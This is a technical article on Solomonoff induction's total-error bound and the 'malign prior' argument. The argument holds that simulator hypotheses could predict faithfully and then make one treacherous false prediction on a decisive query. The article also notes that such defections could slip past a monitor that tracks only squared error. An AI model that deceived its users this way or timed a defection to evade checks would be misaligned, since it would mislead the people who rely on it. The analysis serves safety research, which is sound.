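# Solomonoff Induction's Bound on Total Error and the Treacherous Deviation Strategy

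## Solomonoff induction and the simulators inside it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given a string of past observations, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation by averaging the predictions of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964. No computer can compute the average exactly, because it covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce output. Researchers use the theory as an ideal standard for induction and build practical approximations to it.

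The best-known theorem about Solomonoff induction caps its total expected error over an endless sequence at a constant times the complexity of the process that generates the data. Since 2016 several researchers, most of them concerned with AI safety, have argued that the predictor could stay within this limit and still cause a catastrophe. They argue that some of the programs it averages over contain intelligent beings, who could predict correctly for as long as it suited them and then give one false prediction when it would best serve their purposes.

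### How the predictor works

A sequence predictor takes a finite string x and returns a probability for each symbol that could come next. The symbols are usually bits, which can encode coin tosses, weather records or a camera feed. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that even concept learning, classification and regression reduce to predicting the next item of a sequence.

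A hypothesis ν (nu) is a rule for assigning such probabilities. It gives every finite string x a probability ν(x), and its probability for the symbol a after x is ν(xa)/ν(x). For a fair coin, the right hypothesis gives heads probability one half whatever came before. For a deck of cards in a known order, the right hypothesis is deterministic, giving probability one to the next card and zero to every other card. Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis that a program can compute, and assumes that one of them, the true hypothesis μ (mu), generates the observations.

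Each hypothesis needs a prior weight, its probability before any data. Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and let K(ν), the complexity of ν, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on that machine. The prior weight is then

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down starts with a weight of about one in a million, and one that takes 21 bits starts with half that. Rathmanner and Hutter present this weighting as a way to reconcile two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, so no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero. Occam's razor favors the simplest theory, so longer programs get less weight.

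The factor of one half per bit comes from imagining that a program is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−20), and any particular 21-bit program half as often. One can define Solomonoff's predictor as the probability that the machine, reading endless random bits, prints a string that begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this definition agrees, up to a constant factor, with the one that weights hypotheses by complexity. Program lengths differ between universal machines, so the weights do too.

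The predictor's own probability for a string is the weighted average over all hypotheses, the mixture ξ (xi):

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

Its probability that the symbol a follows x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Data enter through Bayes' rule, which gives each hypothesis a posterior share, the fraction of the total probability that it holds after the observations so far:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

Each time a symbol arrives, Solomonoff induction multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Before rescaling, a deterministic hypothesis keeps all its weight if it predicted the symbol, and otherwise its weight falls permanently to zero. A probabilistic hypothesis loses part of its weight at each step, and loses more when it gave the symbol a lower probability.

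This example uses the string 0101 and assumes that only four hypotheses exist. The program lengths below are invented, and the weights are in units of 1/128 so that they are whole numbers.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 | After 0101 | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 bits | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
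| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 4 bits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| Alternate for four bits, then always 1 | 7 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Total | | 57 | 49 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 100% |

"Always 0" starts with more than half of the total weight, but its weight falls to zero at the second bit. The fair coin's weight halves at every step. For the fifth bit, the alternating hypothesis gives 0 a probability of one, the fair coin gives it one half, and the last hypothesis gives it zero, so the mixture's probability of a 0 is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85.

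The last two hypotheses agree on all four bits, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 8 to 1. More data on which they agree would not change it, since Bayes' rule separates hypotheses only when they gave different probabilities to something that was then observed. If the fifth bit is 0, the hypothesis that switches is ruled out and the alternating one rises to about 94 percent. This correction requires feedback from observing the fifth bit, so it comes only after that bit has been predicted.

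### Programs with inhabitants

A simulator hypothesis is a program that runs a universe whose inhabitants choose the program's output to influence whoever uses the predictor. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), introduced the idea in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with worked examples and replies to objections. Both posts call the inhabitants "consequentialists", meaning agents with preferences about outcomes. A prior is usually called "malign" if it gives such agents significant weight in its predictions.

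The idea sounds less odd once one sees how little the prior weight measures. It counts the bits in a program and ignores running time, so a short program that runs for an astronomical number of steps still counts as simple. Xu lists four kinds of program that would predict what a certain person types next:

- simulate the person and the immediate surroundings;
- simulate the Earth, and look up that person;
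- simulate the universe from its beginning, and look up that person;
- simulate a different universe, one with some reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in that inner simulation.

Simulating the universe from its beginning may well take fewer bits than simulating the Earth alone, because the universe's starting conditions are simpler than those of a planet in mid-history. Finding one person's keyboard inside that universe then takes many bits. Xu uses an imagined programming language, python^10, to show how a seemingly wasteful detour, like one through a different universe, can be the shortest route. This language ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program repeats characters only in the command that executes a quoted string, and puts ordinary Python inside the quotation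 marks. If python^10 had some security property that Python lacks, the shortest programs would lose it, since they would all run their code as Python. A program that reaches our data by way of another universe would likewise include that universe's inhabitants. The example doesn't settle the much-disputed question of whether such programs together outweigh the true hypothesis.

Inhabitants of a simulated universe could affect what a program prints by controlling its output channel, the part of the simulated world that the program reads off as bits. The program has to specify this channel as well as the universe's laws and starting state. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, the channel might be one particular cell, sampled at regular intervals, and anyone who controls the cell controls the output. Xu also describes a program that simulates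 our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could write any message they liked into that program's output by moving iron to the Moon and back. The program is long, so it carries very little weight, and Xu's point is that simulators would look for short ones.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. Christiano used the same phrase for simulators, whose strength is their posterior share. Simulators that predict faithfully, matching the probabilities of the true hypothesis, keep their share relative to the truth and gain share over every hypothesis that predicts worse. Defection, or a treacherous deviation, is a deliberate false prediction after such a record,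 and it uses up the share that the record preserved. The hypothesis in the last row of the table contains no simulators but follows the same course, matching the alternating hypothesis for four bits and departing from it on the fifth.

A defection does lasting damage only if somebody acts on it before the correction comes. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post that grew out of conversations with Christiano and others, describes a case where this could happen. People build a predictor, give it bits from a sensor, and ask it for the next bits, which a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The users can read the forecast immediately, but the real bits go into the predictor only when the year is over. If the forecast was false, the hypotheses responsible would then lose their share of the posterior weight, but the users might already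 have built whatever it recommended. A query is decisive if a wrong answer causes harm that later correction cannot undo.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that the total error bound fails to protect the user runs as follows.

1. When the decisive query arrives, simulator hypotheses hold a large posterior share.
2. They have kept that share by predicting faithfully up to that point.
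3. The simulators can recognize the decisive query when it comes.
4. The harm from a false answer to that query cannot be undone by later correction.
5. The total error bound permits a single large error.

Therefore the bound does not protect the user against a defection on the decisive query.

The conclusion concerns only what the theorem guarantees. Predicting that a defection will happen would also require that the simulators want to mislead this particular user and consider the attempt worthwhile. Premises 1 to 3 describe the programs and their inhabitants, premise 4 describes the user's situation, and only premise 5 is a mathematical claim.

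The small table shows why the word "large" matters in premise 1. The hypothesis that switches has a tenth of the total probability there, and it lowers the mixture's probability of a 0 from about 94 percent to 85. A user who acts on the more probable answer would do the same thing either way. If that hypothesis had nine tenths of the total and the others kept their relative proportions, the mixture would put only about 9 percent on a 0. The relevant quantity is the malign-to-true ratio, the total probability of the defecting hypotheses divided by the probability of the true one. If the alternating hypothesis is true, the ratio is one to eight in the table and a little over ten to one in the altered version.

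Researchers dispute different parts of the argument. Much of the debate has taken place on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists posts from 2018 to 2025. The title of Charlie Steiner's 2022 post grants that the prior is malign but adds that "It's not a big deal." In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside programs cannot, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer somewhere in the world. He thinks an attacker might exploit this gap, though he keeps "many reservations".

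Each premise can fail without the others and needs its own examination. The theorem comes first, because premise 5 depends on its exact terms.

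## The theorem that bounds total prediction error

Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978, fourteen years after the predictor itself. It measures how far the mixture ξ falls short of a forecaster who knows the true hypothesis μ. For a sequence of bits, let p be the probability that μ gives to a 1 at some step, and q the probability that ξ gives to a 1 at the same step, both worked out from the bits that came before. The error at that step is the squared difference (p − q)². The total error bound is then

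Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ ½ · ln(1/w(μ)) = ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

Here Σ sums over all the steps of an infinite sequence, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is the expectation under μ, which is the average over the sequences μ could generate, weighted by their probability.

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the expected total stays below 35 however long the sequence runs. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the expected number of steps on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε is at most this total divided by ε². For the 100-bit hypothesis, the limit is about 3,500 steps for a difference above 0.1 and about 139 for a difference above 0.5. The chance that the actual number is more than 100 times its limit is below 1 percent.

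### The proof

The only fact about ξ that the proof uses is that μ has some positive weight in it. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is w(μ) · μ(x). Leaving out all the others cannot make the sum larger, so for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. In the 0101 example, rescaling the prior weights to add up to one gives the alternating hypothesis a weight of 8/57. The mixture gives the string a larger probability, 10/57.

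Now divide both sides by w(μ) · ξ(x) and take logarithms. For every string that μ allows,

log2( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log2( 1/w(μ) ) = K(μ).

The left side is the difference between two log losses. A forecaster's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so the loss is zero if it was certain and correct, and one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half. For each individual string, whatever its length, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. For 0101, the alternating hypothesis has zero log loss, so the mixture's log loss can be at most log2(57/8) = 2.83 bits. Its actual log loss is log2(57/10) = 2.51 bits.

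This total can be split into single predictions. By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the symbols before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each symbol. For 0101 the four terms are 0.22, 1.91, 0.24 and 0.14 bits. The second is by far the largest because the second bit ruled out "Always 0".

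When μ is itself random, some of these terms can be negative. Suppose that μ is a fair coin and that ξ currently gives heads a probability of ¾. If heads comes up, ξ did better than μ, and the term is log2(½ ÷ ¾) = −0.58 bits. If tails comes up, the term is log2(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Since μ makes both outcomes equally likely, the average is 0.21 bits. This average is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a sequence of bits it is

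d = p · log2(p/q) + (1 − p) · log2((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. Averaging the sum over all the sequences that μ could generate therefore gives a total made up of non-negative terms:

Σ E[d] ≤ K(μ).

What remains is to get from divergence to squared error, using the inequality

(p − q)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · d.

To prove the inequality, we fix p and measure d in natural units by multiplying it by ln 2. We then need to show that d − 2(p − q)² is never negative. This expression is zero at q = p, and its slope as q changes is (q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The second factor is never negative because q(1 − q) is at most ¼. The expression therefore never falls as q moves away from p in either direction, so it is never negative. For the coin above, the squared error is 0.0625 and the right side of the inequality is 0.072. Summing the inequality over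 all steps gives the theorem.

This last step weakens the result, because squared error can never exceed one in a single prediction, whereas divergence grows without limit as ξ's probability for a possible event approaches zero. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, therefore regards the version with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the stronger theorem, and he proves both. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same kind of bound for several other measures of the distance between the forecasts, including the squared excess loss of a decision based on them.

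### Why the published constants differ

Published versions of the theorem give two different bounds, one twice the other. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives the 1978 bound as −½ ln C, where C is the constant in the dominance inequality, here w(μ). Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also includes the factor of ½, giving ½ · ln 2 · K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter give ln 2 · K(μ), without the ½.

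The versions with the half count the squared error for only one of the two symbols, while those without it count the error for every symbol. If ξ gives a 1 too much probability by 0.1, it gives a 0 too little by the same amount, so the squared error is 0.01 for one symbol and 0.02 for both. Counting every symbol is the natural choice when the alphabet has more than two, since the error on one symbol no longer determines the errors on the rest. Solomonoff drops the half when he moves to an alphabet of 0, 1 and a space. For a 100-bit hypothesis, the two limits are 35 and 69 for the same predictions. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears in both because K(μ) is in bits and the inequality between squared error and divergence uses natural logarithms.

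Many statements of the theorem also include an additive constant, written O(1). Part of it comes from programs that print x and then either halt or run forever without printing more. These programs contribute to the probability of x but not to that of x0 or x1, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than one. Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two probabilities at every step so that they add up to one. Rescaling only raises the mixture's probabilities, so dominance still holds. Péter Gács later proved the theorem without rescaling, but with a bound that Solomonoff describes as much larger.

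Solomonoff considered it an advantage that K(μ) depends on the choice of universal machine. A researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful can build short names for them into the machine, which shortens the program for μ and lowers the bound on total error.

Solomonoff also explained why the theorem still holds when the subject changes. If someone asks a predictor algebra questions until its errors are small and then switches to linguistics, the errors will surely grow again. But a μ that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the limit on total error is higher. K(μ) is the length of a description that must cover everything the sequence will ever contain, including subjects that have not yet come up.

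### Counting errors when the truth is deterministic

The bound is simpler and stronger when μ is deterministic, as it is for the digits of π. Then μ gives probability one to every symbol that occurs, so it has no log loss, and the mixture's log loss over the whole sequence is at most K(μ) bits. This bound involves no average because only one sequence can occur.

Suppose a user always guesses the bit to which ξ gives the higher probability. If the guess is wrong, ξ gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so its log loss at that step was at least one bit. Right guesses never reduce the total loss. Hutter shows that the number of wrong guesses is therefore at most log2(1/w(μ)), or K(μ).

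The same argument works with the weights directly. Let the surviving weight be the sum of all the hypotheses' weights before rescaling, as in the bottom row of the table for 0101. Whenever the guess is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was on hypotheses that predicted the wrong bit, and the observation removes it. The surviving weight starts at no more than one and never drops below w(μ), because the true hypothesis keeps all its weight. There can therefore be at most log2(1/w(μ)) wrong guesses.

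A simple example has four deterministic hypotheses: A with weight 1/2, B with 1/4, C with 1/8, and the truth, also with 1/8. The actual sequence is all zeros. A wrongly predicts a 1 at step 1, B at step 2, and C at step 3, and each agrees with the truth until then.

| Step | Surviving weight before | Mistaken hypothesis | Weight removed | Probability ξ gave to the actual bit | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
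| 1 | 1 | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/2 | B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1/4 | C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 4 onward | 1/8 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

The total is 3 bits, which equals the mixture's limit of log2(8). From step 4 on, only the true hypothesis remains, and every prediction is certain and correct. The squared errors over the first three steps add up to 0.75, below their limit of ½ · ln 8 ≈ 1.04.

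The weights tie exactly at each of the first three steps, and the table assumes that the user breaks every tie the wrong way. Slightly different weights, such as 0.52, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.11, make this assumption unnecessary. The mistaken hypothesis then holds a strict majority of the surviving weight at each of these steps, so three wrong guesses are unavoidable. The limit becomes log2(1/0.11) = 3.18, so the user can still make at most three wrong guesses.

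Mistakes can also coincide. If A and B both predict a 1 at step 1 in the original version, the observation removes three quarters of the weight at once, for a log loss of 2 bits, and C's later mistake adds 1 bit. The log loss still totals 3 bits, but there are only two wrong guesses. The calculation doesn't depend on when the mistakes happen, so if A, B and C went wrong at steps 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the table would have the same three rows of errors.

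No other method of guessing can guarantee fewer errors in general. Hutter's argument takes the 2^n possible strings of n bits, continues each one in some fixed way, and gives each resulting sequence the same weight, w = 2^-n. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences has the opposite bit to the predictor's guess at each of the first n steps. The predictor therefore makes n errors on that sequence, which equals log2(1/w).

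### Errors and losses when the truth is random

Even a forecaster who knows μ will make wrong guesses about a random sequence, so the useful number is how many more errors a user of ξ makes. Hutter points out that if the chance of error fell like 1/n² for the informed forecaster and like 1/n for the user of ξ, the informed forecaster would make finitely many errors and the user of ξ infinitely many. The squared differences would still have a finite sum, so Solomonoff's 1978 bound alone would not rule this out.

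Hutter's error bound does. Let N(μ) be the expected number of errors that someone who knows μ makes in the first n guesses, let N(ξ) be the corresponding number for a user of ξ, and write c for ln 2 · K(μ). If both always guess the symbol they consider most probable, then

N(ξ) − N(μ) ≤ c + √(4 · N(μ) · c + c²).

If the informed forecaster makes a finite number of errors, so does the user of ξ. If the informed forecaster makes infinitely many, the user's excess may keep growing, but no faster than the square root of N(μ), so its share of the total tends to zero.

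Hutter illustrates the bound with a dice game. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has the colors reversed. A dealer chooses which die to throw by a fixed rule that the player does not know. The player stakes $3 a round and gets back $5 for naming the right color, so the player makes money only by being wrong less than two fifths of the time. A player who knew the rule would be wrong a third of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average.

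Suppose the rule and the dice together take 20 bits to describe. Over 10,000 rounds the informed player expects 3,333 errors and, by the bound, the user of ξ expects at most 444 more. That total of at most 3,777 is below the 4,000 errors at which the game stops being profitable. By Hutter's general formula, the user of ξ is in profit after at most about 229 · K(μ) rounds, or about 4,600 here. He attributes the long wait to the noise of the dice, which makes the dealer's rule hard to detect.

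At a million rounds, the formula's bound is about 4,300 extra errors. Hutter proves a much tighter bound that applies to this game. If the true probability of a bit always differs from one half by more than ε, the excess is at most c/ε², however many rounds are played. With dice that favor one color by two to one, the margin is one sixth, and the excess stays below about 500. Without such a margin, the square-root formula cannot be improved in general. For some sets of hypotheses, ξ reaches the bound exactly, and for any deterministic predictor there is a case in which its extra errors are at least half the bound.

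Errors are a crude measure when some mistakes cost more than others. Hutter's example is a person who must choose between sunglasses and an umbrella. Sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain, while an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain. The best choice is then to take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above one eighth, even though sunshine is still the likelier outcome. In general, let the user choose at each step the action with the lowest expected loss according to ξ, and scale the losses so that every one lies between 0 and 1. Hutter's bound on total expected loss has the same form as his bound on errors:

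L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ c + √(4 · L(μ) · c + c²).

Here L(μ) is the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and makes the best choice at every step. If L(μ) is zero, someone using ξ has a total expected loss of at most 2c, or about 139 units for a hypothesis of 100 bits.

The meaning of such a number depends on how losses are scaled. One unit is the worst loss that any single step can bring, so if one step has much higher stakes than all the others, that step sets the unit.

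Hutter also proves that the excess at each step is at most √(2d), where d is the divergence between μ and ξ at that step in natural units. If a user's choice has an expected loss at least half a unit worse than the best choice, the divergence at that step must be at least 0.125 natural units, or 0.18 bits. Since the divergences add up to at most K(μ) bits in expectation, the expected number of such steps is at most about 5.5 · K(μ).

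### What exactly the theorem limits

The limit on squared error is an expectation under μ, and an unlucky sequence can exceed it. Suppose a fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. After the first few flips, nearly all the posterior weight shifts to "always heads", and ξ gives heads a probability close to one while the true probability remains one half. Each later flip adds almost 0.25 to the total squared error, which ends up near 250, although the program for a fair coin is only a few bits long. The theorem still holds because μ gives this run a probability of 2^(−1000). *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that, since the total has a limit only in expectation, later losses are small only for "most" of the sequences one might have observed so far. The log-loss inequality from the proof, by contrast, holds for every string. In the run of heads, ξ has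 a much lower log loss than μ.

The expectation also gives no weight to histories that cannot occur. In the example with A, B and C, a first bit of 1 would leave A as the only remaining hypothesis, and ξ would adopt all of A's later predictions, however wild. Those predictions don't count toward the total because μ gives a first bit of 1 zero probability. The theorem limits ξ's prediction errors along the sequence that actually occurs, but ξ's forecasts for questions that nobody asks, or for observations that never come, can be arbitrarily bad.

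An error of a given size adds the same amount to the sum at step 5 as at step 5 billion, however much depends on the prediction. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. Rathmanner and Hutter's version for deterministic sequences allows exceptions, with the probability of a wrong bit at step t below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. They add that the total bounds "say nothing about the nth prediction itself".

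The theorem also requires μ to be computable, because the dominance inequality gives no bound if μ has no weight in the mixture. Hutter relaxes this requirement slightly by showing that the proof still works if μ is missing from the mixture but some computable hypothesis stays within a total divergence of b bits from μ. The limit on total divergence then becomes the complexity of that hypothesis plus b.

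Finally, the predictor must observe each outcome before it makes the next prediction, because the chain rule used in the proof conditions every probability on the actual symbols so far. A single prediction may still cover a long stretch of data, such as a whole essay that arrives all at once. The essay can be treated as one symbol from an enormous but finite alphabet, and Hutter's version of the theorem for general alphabets gives the same bound, since the proof doesn't depend on the alphabet's size. Predicting the essay bit by bit is different, because the predictor then sees each bit before it predicts the next and can correct its forecast.

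Hutter's loss bound also requires that the user's actions do not influence the sequence. Wearing sunglasses meets this condition because it does not change tomorrow's weather. Acting on a forecast of share prices may well change the prices, in which case the theorem no longer applies as it stands.

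## How much error the posterior still allows

The total error bound covers every prediction from the first onward, but a user about to make a decisive query needs to know how much error can still occur. That depends on r, the true hypothesis's share of the posterior at that moment.

After the data x, the mixture's forecast is still a weighted average, with the posterior shares as weights. Write y for any string that could follow x, of any length. Leaving out every term except the true one, as in the proof of dominance, gives

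ξ(y|x) ≥ r · μ(y|x),

and taking logarithms gives

log2( μ(y|x) / ξ(y|x) ) ≤ log2(1/r).

From now on, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most log2(1/r) bits, which we call the remaining allowance, however long the sequence runs. Alexey Chernov, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber state this bound in natural units in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

In the 0101 example, the alternating hypothesis ended with 80 percent of the probability, so its remaining allowance is log2(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. The allowance was 2.83 bits before any data, and the four predictions used up 2.51. When the true hypothesis is deterministic, the allowance always falls by exactly the log loss of the predictions. The 80 percent share also means that the mixture gives a probability of at least 0.8 to the bits alternating forever.

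The share r can be the combined share of μ and every hypothesis that makes the same predictions as μ from now on, even if their past predictions differed.

When the truth is random, the allowance can also rise. After the thousand heads in a row described earlier, the fair coin's share is tiny and its allowance is nearly 1,000 bits. Such histories are rare. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning by imitation, that the inverse of the truth's share, 1/r, never rises in expectation. When the symbol a arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/r by the mixture's probability for a divided by the true one. The expected value of that factor under μ is at most one, because the mixture's probabilities sum to at most one. The chance that the allowance ever climbs more than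 10 bits above its present level is therefore at most one in 1,024.

### When the data describe the truth

The main theorems of Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber limit future error in another way, by how much information about μ the data do not yet contain. Let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it receives x as input, and let n be the number of symbols in x. After x, the mixture's excess log loss is at most

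K(μ|x) + K(n) bits,

plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine.

The proof uses a hypothesis from the mixture that makes the same predictions as the whole mixture for the first n symbols, then reweights every hypothesis by its complexity given those symbols. Describing this hypothesis takes K(n) bits to specify n and a fixed number of bits for everything else, so its weight in the mixture is large enough to guarantee the bound.

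The paper's example is a sequence that repeats one image forever. A random picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 16.8 million colors takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original theorem gives a bound on total error in the millions. Anyone who has seen the picture once or twice would expect it again, and the new bound matches this expectation because K(μ|x) is close to zero after the first picture, so the mixture makes only a small, constant amount of further error. If each picture is treated as a single symbol, the first one accounts for almost all of the 6.3 million bits, so a single prediction can use up nearly all the error the original theorem allows.

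The K(n) term weakens the bound as n grows, since K(n) is at least log2(n) for most n. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber prove that the term is unavoidable for some histories, such as an unbroken run of heads from a fair coin. As the run gets longer, the mixture assigns heads a probability closer to 1, but the coin still lands tails half the time, so the expected loss on the next toss grows with K(n).

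Their second theorem replaces K(n) with a term that depends on how untypical the history x is, as measured by its randomness deficiency, log2(ξ(x)/μ(x)). This is how many fewer bits it takes to encode x with the mixture ξ than with the true distribution μ. The deficiency stays small for typical histories, so the bound no longer grows with the length of the data.

The second theorem also needs a stricter version of K(μ|x), in which a program that outputs μ when given x must still output μ when x gets longer. Without this rule, a program could use the length of x to work out μ. Suppose the true sequence is n zeros followed by ones forever. A short program that receives exactly n zeros can count them to find where the switch happens, so the ordinary K(μ|x) is tiny. But a run of n zeros is no evidence that the next symbol is a 1, so the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of only about 2^(−K(n)).

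Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber note that log2(1/r) and K(μ|x) are not equal, even approximately. The error limits based on these two quantities both hold, so the smaller one applies. The limit based on r is more useful for studying defection because it has no unspecified constant.

### One joint defection or many separate ones

In the earlier example with four deterministic hypotheses, A, B and C went wrong at three separate steps, and the user faced an even chance of error at each. Now let all three predict a 1 at step 1. Together they hold 7/8 of the weight, so the mixture gives the false answer a probability of 7/8, and when the 0 arrives, its log loss is log2(8) = 3 bits. This uses up the whole allowance and leaves only the true hypothesis. The user makes one error instead of as many as three, but this time the predictor was confident in the wrong answer. The sum of squared errors is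 nearly the same in both cases, at 0.77 for the joint defection and 0.75 for the separate ones.

For a larger case, suppose the truth is deterministic and has a posterior share of r = 2^(−20), about one in a million, while defecting hypotheses hold the rest. The bound then allows 20 bits of total error. The defectors can split into groups that defect at different steps, and each group's fraction of the surviving weight sets the probability that the mixture gives to that group's false answer.

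| Probability of the false answer each time | Number of defections the allowance covers | Wrong guesses if the user picks the likelier answer | Expected wrong answers if the user draws answers from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,379 | 0 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 131 | 0 | 13.1 |
| 50% | 20 | up to 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

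The last column has an upper limit. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that when the truth is deterministic, the probabilities given to false answers sum to at most ln(1/w(μ)). Counted from now on, the limit is ln(1/r), or 13.9 here, and only many tiny defections come close to it. The bottom row is the opposite extreme. It uses all 20 bits of log loss but adds only 1 to the sum of squared errors, whose limit is 6.9. Someone who monitored only squared error would see six-sevenths of that limit remaining after every defector had defected.

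False hypotheses that defect at different times can use up a large error allowance while causing few wrong predictions. Suppose about a million hypotheses, including the true one, have equal shares of the posterior, and each false one defects alone at a different step. The first defection shifts the forecast by one part in a million. The total log loss is still 20 bits, but it is spread over a million steps, and a user who picks the likelier answer is never misled before the last defection, when two hypotheses remain and the odds are even.

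This protection comes from averaging over the hypotheses. A predictor that followed only the hypothesis with the most weight could be wrong a million times on the same sequence if each defector began with slightly more weight than the true hypothesis. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain that an error by the full mixture eliminates hypotheses holding half of the total weight, whereas an error by the leading hypothesis may eliminate only that one.

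Joint defection also has a weakness if simulators want different things. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen observes that hypotheses with different goals must make different false predictions to get different effects. Suppose a query asks for a design, which allows many possible answers, and a thousand equally weighted factions of simulators each promote their own. If they all defect on that query and the truth has a millionth of the posterior weight, each false design gets about a tenth of a percent. The true answer almost certainly still won't be the one given, but no faction can count on getting its own design. On a yes-or-no question there is only one false answer, so the factions' weights add up.

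### What a small share can do

All these cases assume that the defectors hold nearly everything. Suppose instead that a group holds a share s, and that all the other hypotheses together would give some outcome the probability h. If the group gives it g, the mixture's probability is

s · g + (1 − s) · h,

which differs from h by s · (g − h), and so by no more than s. A group with a 1 percent share can move any prediction by at most one percentage point. If the others put 90 percent on an answer and the group puts nothing on it, the mixture still gives it 89.1 percent. When the group turns out to be wrong, it loses its whole share, and the mixture has suffered a log loss of about 0.0145 bits beyond what the others would have suffered.

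One percentage point is a small change to a probability of 90 percent but can be an enormous one for a rare event. If the other hypotheses give a fire tonight a chance of one in a billion, the group can raise it to one in a hundred, and someone who evacuates a building whenever the chance of fire is above half a percent would then evacuate. A user who draws answers at random from the mixture also has a 1 percent chance of receiving whatever the group proposes. A small share is therefore harmless for users who act on the likelier answer and whose other hypotheses are not close to a tie.

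### How large is the malign-to-true ratio?

Premise 1 of the argument is that simulators hold a large posterior share when the decisive query arrives. More data will not settle whether they do, because the ratio of malign to true weight stays where the prior put it as long as the simulators predict faithfully. If the data have eliminated every other hypothesis and this ratio is R, the true hypothesis has a posterior share of 1/(1 + R), and the posterior still allows up to log2(1 + R) bits of error. That is 0.014 bits when the ratio is one to a hundred and one bit when the two sides are equal. When the ratio is 2^100, it is 100 bits, and the true hypothesis has a share of about one in 10^30.

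A ratio of 2^100 arises if the simulators' program is only 100 bits shorter than the shortest program for the truth, a difference of about a dozen typed characters.

The post on imitation learning describes a predictor that copies a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. How often it must ask depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the honest model's. In the discussion, Christiano assigned "significant probability" to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would make the method unworkable. He argued that if a model of the demonstrator takes a trillion bits to describe, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he would find it surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous models were that close in length. He added that if a treacherous model had a 100-bit advantage, adding useless bits to it would produce around 2^100 variants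 still simpler than the honest model.

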